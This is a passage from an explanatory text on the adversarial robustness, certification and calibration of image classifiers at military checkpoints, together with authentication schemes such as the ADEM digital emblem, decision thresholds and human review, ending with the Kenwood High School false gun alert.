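Developers can also try to make the label harder to change, so that fewer people need a second look. They can train the network on attacked images, or prove that no change below a certain size alters its answer. Either way, they have to define which changes an adversary may make. In nearly all published work, these are only small changes to pixels or a patch of limited size.

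### Training on the worst version of each image

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average penalty on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the penalty low even after an attacker has altered each image in the worst permitted way. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the objective, which in words is

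minimum over weights of the average over images of [ maximum over permitted changes of the penalty on the changed image ]

For each batch of training images, the software does the following:

1. It attacks each image with the repeated gradient steps described earlier, starting from a small random change. It usually takes ten steps of two brightness levels (out of 255), and no pixel may end up more than eight levels from its original value.
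2. It adjusts the weights to lower the penalty on the altered images, using the original labels.

The attack approximates the maximum, and the adjustment works towards the minimum. The software has to attack the images again after each adjustment, because the new weights have new weaknesses. A training step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Adversarial training discourages a classifier from spreading its evidence thinly over many pixels, because the largest shift an attacker can cause is the permitted change per pixel times the total size of the weights. The earlier linear classifier had 10,000 weights averaging 0.1 in size, so an attacker who changed each pixel by 0.01 could shift its sum by 10. If the classifier used only 100 pixels, with weights of 1, the same attacker could shift the sum by just 1. The sum for the man with the rifle would rise from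 −4 to −3, and his probability of being protected from 1.8% to 4.7%. But the classifier would lose any weak evidence in the other 9,900 pixels, which is often useful on ordinary images.

In principle, the permitted changes could include a change of clothes. Suppose the simulated attacker can put a medic's coat on any fighter, and fighters in coats look exactly like medics. In the earlier example of 90 medics and 100 fighters, the worst case is that all 100 fighters wear coats. The network is then trained on the same kind of picture labelled "protected" 90 times and "threatening" 100 times, and its average penalty is lowest if it gives "protected" a probability of 47%. It would no longer be falsely confident about people in coats, but it still could not tell a medic from a fighter.

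### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows how much accuracy the adversarially trained models lose on average on unaltered photographs, compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

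| Photographs and permitted change | Models | Average cost | Most robust model, ordinary photographs | Most robust model, attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per pixel | 98 | 7.6 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per pixel | 38 | 17.5 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per pixel | 30 | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

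The total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, which is measured from 0 to 1. About half the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Among exact matches only, the average drop ranged from 4 to 14 points.

Training against attack also has a large benefit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested an ordinary network that classified 94.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly but none of the attacked ones. But even the most robust model in the table gets a quarter of CIFAR-10 photographs wrong when an attacker can change each pixel by about 3% of its range. A 7.6-point loss of accuracy on ordinary images would mean 76 more errors at a checkpoint with 1,000 visitors. The loss might be smaller with only two labels, since it was much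 smaller with ten categories than with a hundred.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and some results published elsewhere are better. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 95.8% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 75.0% on attacked ones, which is nearly the same robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 83.9% on ordinary photographs and 71.0% on attacked ones, after training first on a web collection of about a billion captioned images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the models from that 2024 paper to represent large robust networks.

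More computing power alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted, from the trend across models of different sizes, that accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance with 2024 methods would take 25,000 advanced chips about 3,000 years. In a small test, people also got only about 90% of the attacked images right, because the attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Part of the models' remaining shortfall from perfect accuracy is therefore due to faulty test images.

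Scores also depend heavily on the attack used. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and, in all but one case, found lower accuracy than the models' designers had reported, often by more than 10 points. A common reason is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the network's errors. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, while others succeed. Talluri also describes a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the testers counted only the most damaging attack on each model, the models did worse than random guessing.

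### Whether robust models are less overconfident

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models with ordinary versions of the same designs. The ordinary models were highly confident whether right or wrong, and the robust ones were less confident in both cases. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, the average calibration error was 0.19 for the robust models and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. These figures cannot be the ECE as defined earlier, because an overconfident network that is right 95% of the time can have an ECE of at most 0.05. They may give more weight to the worst bins, and are useful only for comparing the two groups.

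Robust networks are less confident than ordinary ones, but not necessarily better calibrated. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. Since the robust models in Bunzel's comparison classified 87% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly on average, many of them are probably underconfident. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found that across 11 designs on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% and, if anything, raised the calibration error slightly. They found no significant link between robustness and calibration across all 326 models in their study.

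Adversarial training makes networks less confident, but operators can't assume that the new confidence is accurate. If they kept a 90% threshold for abstention after switching to a robust network, they might have to check almost everyone. They could correct underconfidence on ordinary images with a temperature below 1, but that would also raise the network's confidence about disguised fighters. Grabinski and colleagues found that low confidence was a useful warning of errors in robust models, but under a kind of attack missing from the models' training, it was about as weak a warning as in ordinary models. A disguise such as a medic's coat is also missing from the training of a network trained against small changes in pixels.

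### Images on which robust networks and people disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether networks that resist small changes to an image also categorize images more as people do. They used four robust ImageNet networks, two at a time, and chose a different category for each, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. Search software then adjusted the input to an image generator until each network favoured the category chosen for it, usually with high confidence. This produced 1,008 images. For each image, ten of the sixty participants chose between its two categories.

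| Human choices | Agreement with the networks | Agreement with the majority of other people |
|---|---|---|
| All choices | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| Choices people called certain | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |

Each range covers the four networks, and each network's figures include only images built to make it disagree with another network. The networks matched people's choices no more often than chance, even on images that all ten people put in the same category. Two networks that always disagree must average 50% between them, but one could have agreed with people far more often than the other. In simulations where one network judged as people do, it matched their choices 86% to 88% of the time.

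The researchers also tested 17 other robust networks that they had not used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that scored better against attacks did not agree with people more often.

Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to natural images, and the generated images lay farther away. Results from Salvatore and colleagues suggest that the region beyond its control is large. They started from random noise and altered it until a network was over 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. For an ordinary network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 independent directions out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a category. The range was narrower for more robust networks, but even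 the best still gave confident labels to vast numbers of images that no person would label that way.

The study used pictures of animals and vehicles, chosen because networks disagreed about them, so its percentages do not apply to a checkpoint. But it shows that a robust network can be confidently wrong about something obvious to a guard.

### Randomized smoothing

An attack that fails does not prove that no attack can succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, described a method that does provide a proof. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and classifies them all. The most common answer becomes the label. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ the probability of the most common answer and *p*₂ the probability of the runner-up, no change smaller than the following distance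 can alter the label:

radius = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of the curve lies below that point, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With *σ* at 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the original image, and an attacker's change moves the centre. With two labels, the classifier most vulnerable to this move has a flat boundary at right angles to it. If 99% of the copies get the label "threatening", that boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. Since the standard deviation is 0.5, the attacker must move the centre 2.33 × 0.5, or 1.16, to reach the boundary, where half the copies get the other label. Any other classifier that gives 99% of the copies the same label can withstand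 at least as large a move.

The software can only estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the operators can be 99% sure that the true probability is at least 99.5%, which gives a radius of 1.30. With 100,000 copies, the radius would be only about 2.

Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The table gives their results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one listed.

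| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Researchers have improved on these figures since 2019, but a change of clothes alters an image far more than these certificates allow. Suppose a shirt covers 100 by 100 pixels, each with three colour values, and a different shirt changes every value by 0.5. The distance is √(30,000 × 0.5²), or about 87, which is 75 times the radius of 1.16. To certify that distance with the same probabilities, the operators would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 37, on a scale where the whole range from black to white is 1, and nothing in the picture would remain recognisable.

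The proof also guarantees only that the label stays the same. If the network labels 99% of the noisy copies of a disguised fighter's image "protected", the certificate guarantees that small changes to the image will not alter that wrong label.

*CalCErt* points out that certifying a label does not certify the classifier's confidence in it. In the example with a radius of 1.16, a change of 1.0 cannot alter the label, but it could cut the share of copies with that label from 99% to 63%. A system that abstains below 90% would then send the person to the guard.

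### Certificates against patches

A sticker or printed badge can completely change the pixels it covers, but it covers only part of the picture. Certified defences against patches therefore assume a limit on the area changed instead of on how much the pixel values change. Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, worked with PatchCleanser, a method that uses a set of blank masks placed so that at least one completely covers any permitted patch.

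1. The software classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it gives that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each masked image with a minority answer and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If the minority answer never changes, it gives that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this check, it gives the majority answer.

Suppose the network labels an image correctly under every possible pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch to it. At least one mask in the first round hides the patch and produces the correct answer, so a unanimous answer must be correct. A wrong minority answer fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct answer. If the patch fools the network on most of the masked images, the mask that hides it produces a correct minority answer, which passes the second round because the patch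 stays hidden. The final answer is therefore correct whatever the patch looks like.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends certified patch defences to images with several labels, notes that the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Developers can calculate the guarantee for test images but not for an image of a stranger at the barrier, because the calculation requires the correct labels. *MRCert* (2026) addresses how to certify images that may already carry a patch when the system receives them.

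Using PatchCleanser with normally trained classifiers, Saxena and Verma could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic sign images, because one mask could hide the small symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. When they trained a classifier on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, the certified share rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, and accuracy against actual patches rose from 74.6% to 85.7%.

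A checkpoint classifier would have the same difficulty with small weapons. If a mask covers a man's pistol, he looks unarmed in the image, and "protected" is a reasonable label. Training on masked images helps if other evidence remains visible, such as a holster or part of a sign's symbol. If the pistol was the only visible evidence, the network would have to learn to label people threatening for no visible reason.

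The guarantee also requires the patch to fit under one mask. That is reasonable for a badge, but a mask large enough to cover a coat would cover most of the person. *CertMask* (2025), which reduces the computation needed, leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work.

### Testing with people in disguise

None of these benchmarks includes an armed person in a borrowed coat, so operators have to test for that themselves. They can use the same volunteers who wear staged disguises to measure calibration. Each volunteer should walk up to the camera twice, once with a dummy rifle in plain view and once with it under a disguise. Comparing the same person with and without the disguise separates the effect of the disguise from the effect of the person's build or walk. Real medics should take part too, because a classifier could catch every disguised volunteer just by flagging everyone in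 a medic's coat. The classifier's training data should not include the same volunteers or coats, since it might have learned to recognise them.

Testing only against a fixed set of disguises could make a classifier look more robust than it is, as happened with many earlier defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which says testers should adapt their attacks to the defence, try several different kinds, and run each attack long enough to reach its full strength. For a checkpoint classifier, testers could give a separate team the knowledge a real adversary is assumed to have in the threat model. The team would see the results of each round and change its disguises until several rounds brought no improvement.

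The team also has to design its attacks against the classifier that the operators will use. In the study by Reznik and colleagues, the four networks agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time on images built to divide other networks, but only about half the time on images built against themselves. Testers who reuse disguises from a trial of another system could likewise miss a classifier's worst errors. Retraining can create new weaknesses, so the operators would need to repeat the test after each update.

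As with calibration, the operators should report results for disguised people separately. If a classifier misses 18 of 900 undisguised volunteers and 60 of 100 disguised ones, the overall miss rate is only 7.8%. The operators should also report how many of those 60 the classifier scored with enough confidence for the barrier to open without a check, and how many real medics it flagged at the same threshold.

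Even an average miss rate across disguises can mislead. If testers try ten disguises 30 times each, and nine never work while the tenth always does, the average miss rate is 10%, but a fighter who learns which one works will get through every time. The result for the most successful disguise therefore matters most, as the worst attack did in the test Talluri describes. But that disguise's success rate in a small test may be partly luck. If all ten disguises really worked 10% of the time, there would be about an even chance that at least one succeeded six or more times out of 30. Testers should retest the most successful disguise with new volunteers before reporting its rate.

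A classifier that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If its true miss rate is *r*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The usual upper limit on *r* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, roughly 3 / *n*.

| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

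With 60 disguised fighters a month, a miss rate of 1% would let about seven through in a year.

The trials also have to be independent. If 30 volunteers each walk past ten times in the same coat, the classifier will tend to give each person the same label every time. A standard approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*c*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *c* is the correlation between results from the same person. If *c* is 0.5, the 300 walks count as only about 55 independent trials, and a miss rate of 5% is still plausible. Counting every frame of video as a trial would exaggerate the evidence far more. Testers would get the most evidence from 300 walks by using 300 different people.

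## Evidence that does not depend on appearance

When 60 fighters and 90 medics arrive at the checkpoint in the same coats, an image classifier cannot tell them apart, however many photographs it was trained on. The operators need evidence that does not depend on clothing, such as a reading from a sensor that detects a rifle under cloth, or a credential that only real medics hold.

### Adding up the evidence

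Taking logarithms turns the odds form of Bayes' rule into a sum, to which each new piece of evidence adds a term:

log odds after = log odds before + log ratio for source 1 + log ratio for source 2

The sum is correct only if the two sources are independent given the person's status. Among medics, and separately among fighters, a flag from one source must not make a flag from the other more likely.

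Suppose a thermal camera and a radar that penetrates cloth each flag 80% of the fighters with hidden rifles and 10% of the medics, because of their equipment. A flag is then 8 times as likely for a fighter as for a medic, and the natural logarithm of 8 is 2.08. The absence of a flag is 20% / 90%, or 0.22, times as likely for a fighter as for a medic, and the logarithm of that ratio is −1.50. Before either reading, the log odds that a person in a coat is a fighter are ln(60 / 90), or −0.41.

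| Readings | Log odds of being a fighter | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors flag the person | −0.41 + 2.08 + 2.08 = 3.75 | 97.7% |
| One sensor does | −0.41 + 2.08 − 1.50 = 0.17 | 54% |
| Neither does | −0.41 − 1.50 − 1.50 = −3.41 | 3.2% |

If the guard searches everyone with at least one flag, he finds about 58 of the 60 fighters and searches 17 medics. With one sensor he would find 48 fighters and search 9 medics.

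### One disguise against two sensors

A second ordinary camera beside the first would add almost no evidence. If the first records a white coat, the second will too, whoever is wearing it, so the second picture's log ratio given the first is close to zero. Software that added the second picture's full log ratio to the first would count the coat twice.

Different kinds of sensor can also fail together. Suppose half the fighters get a coat lining that makes a sensor flag them no more often than it flags medics. The table shows who passes both sensors unflagged.

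| Lining | Fighters unflagged (of 60) | Medics unflagged (of 90) | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 72.9 | 3.2% |
| Works against one sensor | 6.6 | 72.9 | 8.3% |
| Works against both | 25.5 | 72.9 | 26% |

In the last row, a guard who still used the old ratios would believe that only 3.2% of these people were fighters.

The clothes that Zhu and colleagues patterned for visible and thermal cameras come close to the last row. If the separate visible-light and thermal detectors had missed people on film independently of each other, a person would have escaped both about 1% of the time in ordinary clothes and 39% of the time in the patterned clothes. The true figures are probably higher, because some conditions make a person harder for both detectors to find. Distance, for example, makes a person smaller in both pictures.

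### Heat, radar, movement and context

Some weapons already combine sensors. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches a radius of about 150 metres using infrared, radar and natural microwave radiation. It attacks an object without human confirmation if the object meets two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. If each criterion wrongly matched a farm lorry 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two would match it only 2.8% of the time.

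An armoured ambulance would get no such benefit. Armies often build ambulances on the same vehicles as troop carriers, so an ambulance can have the same shape, the same steel and an equally warm engine. All three criteria then have a likelihood ratio near 1 for protected status, however well they distinguish armour from lorries. Hinck and colleagues show two British vehicles of the same type, one used by engineers and one by medics, that differ mainly in small painted emblems, which are visible only to an ordinary camera.

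Movement over time is harder to fake than clothing, because a fighter has to keep up the act. Treating patients all day is much better evidence of protected status than walking twenty metres to a barrier. In their earlier paper, Hinck and colleagues suggest that software could learn to distinguish injured soldiers from active ones by tracking radio tags. They cite as precedent a system that detected unusual behaviour by elderly people at home, but this was not a test on soldiers, including soldiers pretending to be hurt.

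Behaviour can also mislead. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians. Human error caused the vast majority. Often someone had linked intelligence to the wrong place or person, or had seen hostile intent in a civilian's actions. The analysis covers only cases that ended in harm, so it cannot show how often behaviour led to a correct judgement. But it is a reason to measure the likelihood ratio for "acting suspiciously" before treating it as large.

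Context includes where a person or building is and what other people have reported about it. A hospital's entry on a no-strike list, for example, does not depend on its appearance. But such evidence helps only if forces consult it in time. The hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen that forces mistook for military targets were on such a list. Most of the attacks in Yemen followed targeting decisions made at short notice, and Devitt and colleagues note that the usual planning, including a check of the list, may not suit such operations.

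### Asking for proof of status

Authentication replaces the question "does this person look like a medic?" with "can this person prove it?". The usual tool is a digital signature. Its owner has a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them. At the checkpoint it could work as follows:

1. The health ministry gives each medic a card containing a private key, and signs a statement that the matching public key belongs to a medic until a certain date.
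2. At the barrier, a reader sends the card a new random number.
3. The card signs the number and returns it with the ministry's statement.
4. The reader checks both signatures.

A recording of yesterday's reply is useless because today's number is different. Wearing a coat doesn't affect the check either. If 95% of medics have a working card and 2% of fighters have a stolen one, about 86 medics and one fighter in a coat present valid cards, so 98.6% of the people who present valid cards are medics.

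The card proves only that the key is present, so the guard still has to check that the person holding the card is its owner. A fighter might also use a radio link to pass the reader's number to a real medic's card somewhere else and send that card's reply back to the reader.

### A radio emblem for hospitals

Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that works across several frequencies, because a weapon approaching from a great distance cannot check an identity card. A hospital would send out a radar signal, and the weapon would calculate the hospital's location from that signal and its own satellite position. The weapon would then check a database for a protected site registered there. If it found one, it would send a radio query to a tag at the hospital and break off the attack when the tag replied.

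The database makes a copied beacon less useful, since a barracks transmitting a hospital's signal would not be at the hospital's recorded location. But the weapon may have no connection to the database, or walls and other radio traffic may block the tag's signal. The researchers suggest that a human decide unclear cases. Armies would have to fit older weapons with new sensors or retire them.

Wounded soldiers and mobile medics cannot carry a radar transmitter. To protect them, the researchers return to the idea of identifying fighters instead. Manufacturers would put radio tags in all hand-held weapons, and an attacking system would spare anyone without a tag. Every state and manufacturer would have to take part, and someone would have to fit tags to all existing weapons. A fighter would also have a strong reason to remove his tag, because it would reveal his position and the system would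 spare him without it.

### ADEM, the Red Cross's digital emblem

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing an emblem for computer systems so that military cyber units can tell when a server belongs to, say, a hospital. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the organisation settled on a design called ADEM, the Authentic Digital Emblem, after nearly four years of consultations.

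*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) sets out the format. An emblem is a small file that lists the internet addresses of the protected services, with a start date and an expiry date. The hospital signs it. An authority, such as a state, signs an endorsement of the hospital's public key, and can limit which addresses the hospital may mark and for how long. The cyber unit's software checks the signatures, the dates and whether the emblem stays within the authority's limits. The result is strongest if the unit already trusts the authority.

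No central body issues digital emblems. D’Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHL’s lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, explain that the ICRC wants to keep the system used for painted emblems, in which each user's competent authority authorizes their use. They also want units to be able to check an emblem without the owner noticing, as a pilot can look at a red cross on a roof. Otherwise a check could warn the owner of a coming attack, and attackers would stop checking.

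Decentralisation makes trust difficult because the enemy's government may be the only one that endorses a hospital in its territory. A valid signature proves who made the claim, but not that the claim is true. Linker (2024), in *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem*, gives the example of a state that marks its internet censorship computers as protected. ADEM addresses this through accountability, requiring organisations to record their main keys in public logs so that they cannot later deny having used them. Linker adds that a unit may observe whether a marked system behaves like a medical one, which again requires a second source of evidence.

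### Stolen, copied, jammed and revoked credentials

Someone who steals a hospital's signing key can mark any address that the endorsement allows. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft list of requirements, says that any authorisation scheme must plan for stolen keys, for example by revoking them or using credentials that expire quickly. The sample emblem in Linker's specification lasts about 31 days, which would be a long time to trust an emblem signed with a stolen key. The specification leaves open how units should check for revoked certificates, but recommends offline lists. These avoid a live query that might reveal that a unit is checking, but they can be out of date.

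Copying an ADEM file to another computer is not enough to protect that computer, because the file names the address it covers. But Liskij, Ding and colleagues point out in *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) that a dishonest administrator could give the hospital's address to a military computer, or route the military computer's traffic through the hospital's computer. *ADEM* (2023), which introduced the design, analyses its security against an attacker on the network, which is a different threat from an owner who cheats.

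Liskij and colleagues propose that secure hardware inside a protected computer generate a new token for each outgoing encrypted connection. The cyber unit must first break into the computer and leave a small program there. The unit can then use the token to confirm that its program and the secure hardware are on the same machine, and nobody can fake this by rerouting a connection. Their prototype took about 144 milliseconds to generate a token. Anyone who extracted the key from the hardware, as researchers have done with similar hardware, could copy the emblem.

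Jamming makes a protected site look unmarked. An enemy could drown out a hospital's radar signal, and Linker notes that anyone able to alter an ADEM emblem in transit can invalidate it by changing a single bit. The designers of a weapon then have to decide how it should respond when it receives no signal. If it attacks, a jammer can remove a hospital's protection, but if it holds back, a jammer can protect a barracks.

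Fainchtein and colleagues also require that owners be able to withdraw an emblem, because it can attract attacks. In an earlier version of the draft, they warn that somebody could save a withdrawn emblem and present it again, which is another reason for emblems to expire quickly.

### How far standardisation has come

Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) reports that the ICRC presented a prototype in July 2026, after several national Red Cross societies had tested it. The next phase of testing will take several years. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) adds that it has not yet been decided who would certify humanitarian organisations.

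The International Telecommunication Union and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) have to agree on technical standards. *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the charter of the IETF's working group, calls for a list of requirements, then an architecture, then a protocol, strictly in that order. In July 2026 the requirements were still a draft, and Jensen (2026), in *DIEM Architecture Example*, had only just offered a possible architecture. States would also have to change the law, either by amending a technical annex to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions or by negotiating a new protocol to the Conventions, which would take longer.

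The charter limits the first protocol to things with an internet domain name. It excludes QR codes, Bluetooth and the short-range radio used in contactless cards, the methods that would suit a person at a barrier.

### People who have nothing to show

The schemes protect very different things, and none of them gives an ordinary civilian a credential.

| Scheme | What it marks | Stage |
|---|---|---|
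| Light and radio signals | Some medical ships and aircraft | In use |
| Radar beacon with radio tag | Hospitals, medical tents and other fixed sites | Proposal |
| Tags in weapons | Armed people, with everyone else protected | Proposal |
| ADEM | Servers, networks and other online services | Prototype |
| Oblivious Digital Tokens | Individual computers | Research prototype |

Fainchtein and colleagues note that most humanitarian medical organisations, even those with permission to use the red cross, use their own logos instead. They list journalists and peacekeepers as possible future users of digital emblems, but so far these uses are only ideas for later standards.

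A signal can also reveal its sender's location to an enemy. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that people might have had the same fear about marked ambulances in 1864, but that the opposite proved true. His comparison is encouraging about forces that want to obey the law, but Devitt and colleagues cite New York Times investigations that found deliberate attacks by Russia and Syria on medical facilities, and a beacon would make such attacks easier. The added risk is probably small for a large hospital in a well-known location, and greater for a medical team that moves every night.

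The most dangerous mistake would be to treat a missing signal as a sign of threat. Suppose the checkpoint introduces the medics' cards, and over a month 900 civilians (90 of them medics) and 100 fighters arrive. About 814 civilians and 98 fighters have no valid card, so 89% of the people without one are civilians. Liskij and colleagues make the same point about computers, where an invalid token does not show that a device is unprotected, because someone may have tampered with it.

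A missing card can help a guard tell fighters from medics among people in medics' coats. If 95% of medics had cards, only four or five medics in coats would lack one, compared with about 59 fighters, so the guard would have good reason to question anyone without a card. If only 30% of medics had cards, 63 medics in coats would lack one, and a person without a card would be about as likely to be a medic as a fighter. In either case, a medic who has lost the card is still a medic, and the law presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

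## Thresholds, human reviewers and the law

If a guard learns that a person in a medic's coat has a 40% chance of being a fighter, he has good reason to search the person. But soldiers who shot people on the same evidence would kill more medics than fighters. The probability needed to justify an action depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

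Let *p* be the probability that a person is threatening, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed threat. Treating the person as a threat is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Treating them as protected has an expected cost of *pM*. The first option is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. A guard who searches anyone with at least a 20% probability of being threatening is acting as if a missed threat were four times as bad as an unnecessary search, because 1 / (1 + 4) is 20%. For a decision to shoot, the false alarm is the worse mistake. If harming a protected person is 20 times as bad as missing a threat, the threshold is 20 / 21, or 95.2%. The man who carried his rifle openly had a 92% probability of being threatening,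 so under these thresholds a guard would search him but a soldier would not shoot him. The figure of 20 is a moral judgement that can't be derived from training data.

The rule also depends on *p* being accurate. Suppose a system gives 100 people a 97% probability of being threatening, but only 80 of them are. Shooting them all harms 20 protected people, each counted as 20 units of harm, for a total of 400. Sparing them all does 80 units of harm, one for each threatening person. Following the rule means shooting all 100, which does five times as much harm as sparing them. With a threshold this high, even a small error can make the decision wrong, as when the system gives 97% but the correct figure is 94%.

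Disguise causes the opposite error. In the earlier example, 60 of the 150 people in medics' coats were fighters. If missing a threat is four times as bad as searching a harmless person, letting all 150 through does 240 units of harm and searching them all does 90. The guard's 20% threshold is right for that ratio. But if the classifier gives each of them a 5% probability of being threatening, as it did the man with the hidden rifle, the guard searches nobody.

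Operators can set a threshold without trusting the scores by counting the mistakes at each setting on people whose status they know. The table shows these counts for the earlier week in which ten of 1,000 people were threatening. Each false alarm has a weight of 1.

| Guard stops anyone at or above | Missed threats | False alarms | Total cost if a missed threat costs 4 | Total cost if it costs 100 |
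|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 10 | 26 | 410 |
| 20% | 2 | 60 | 68 | 260 |
| 4% | 1 | 300 | 304 | 400 |

If a missed threat is 4 times as bad as a wrongful stop, the formula gives a threshold of 20%, but 50% works better on the test counts. The scores must therefore be too high. When the guard lowers the threshold from 50% to 20%, he stops 52 more people, two of whom are threatening, so only about 4% of people with scores between 20% and 50% are threatening. If a missed threat is 100 times as bad, the formula gives 1%, but 20% is the best of the three settings. The counts go out of date too, because they describe the people who came during the test, and fighters may later change their clothes.

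### What people do with a displayed probability

Many systems leave the final decision to a person who sees the score. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with the help of a model's prediction. When the screen also showed the model's confidence, people followed the model more when it was confident, but their final answers were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that people can correct a model's mistakes only if they know something the model does not. A guard who sees the same picture as the classifier may have no such knowledge.

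Displayed confidence can also do harm if it is wrong. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that people had difficulty noticing when a model's confidence was miscalibrated, and made worse decisions as a result. In a second experiment, the researchers told people how well calibrated the model was. This helped people notice the problem, but they then relied on the model too little, and their decisions did not improve. Neither experiment tested guards facing armed people, so the size of the effect at a checkpoint is unknown.

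Reviewers may also never see the most dangerous mistakes. If the software forwards only possible threats, a reviewer can reject a false alarm but cannot catch someone the software let through. In the earlier month with 60 disguised fighters, the classifier missed 61% of all fighters, and even perfect reviewers who checked only its alerts would not lower that figure. To find missed threats, the operators would also have to check some of the people labelled "protected", using a search or other evidence besides the picture.

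### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

In a Maryland case, human reviewers quickly corrected a false alarm, but armed police still came. On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting for a lift home outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged a crisp packet held by one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, as a possible gun. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

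| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local police station |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

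Under the district's procedure, trained safety staff decide whether to call the police. Other administrators receive alerts and cancellations only for information.

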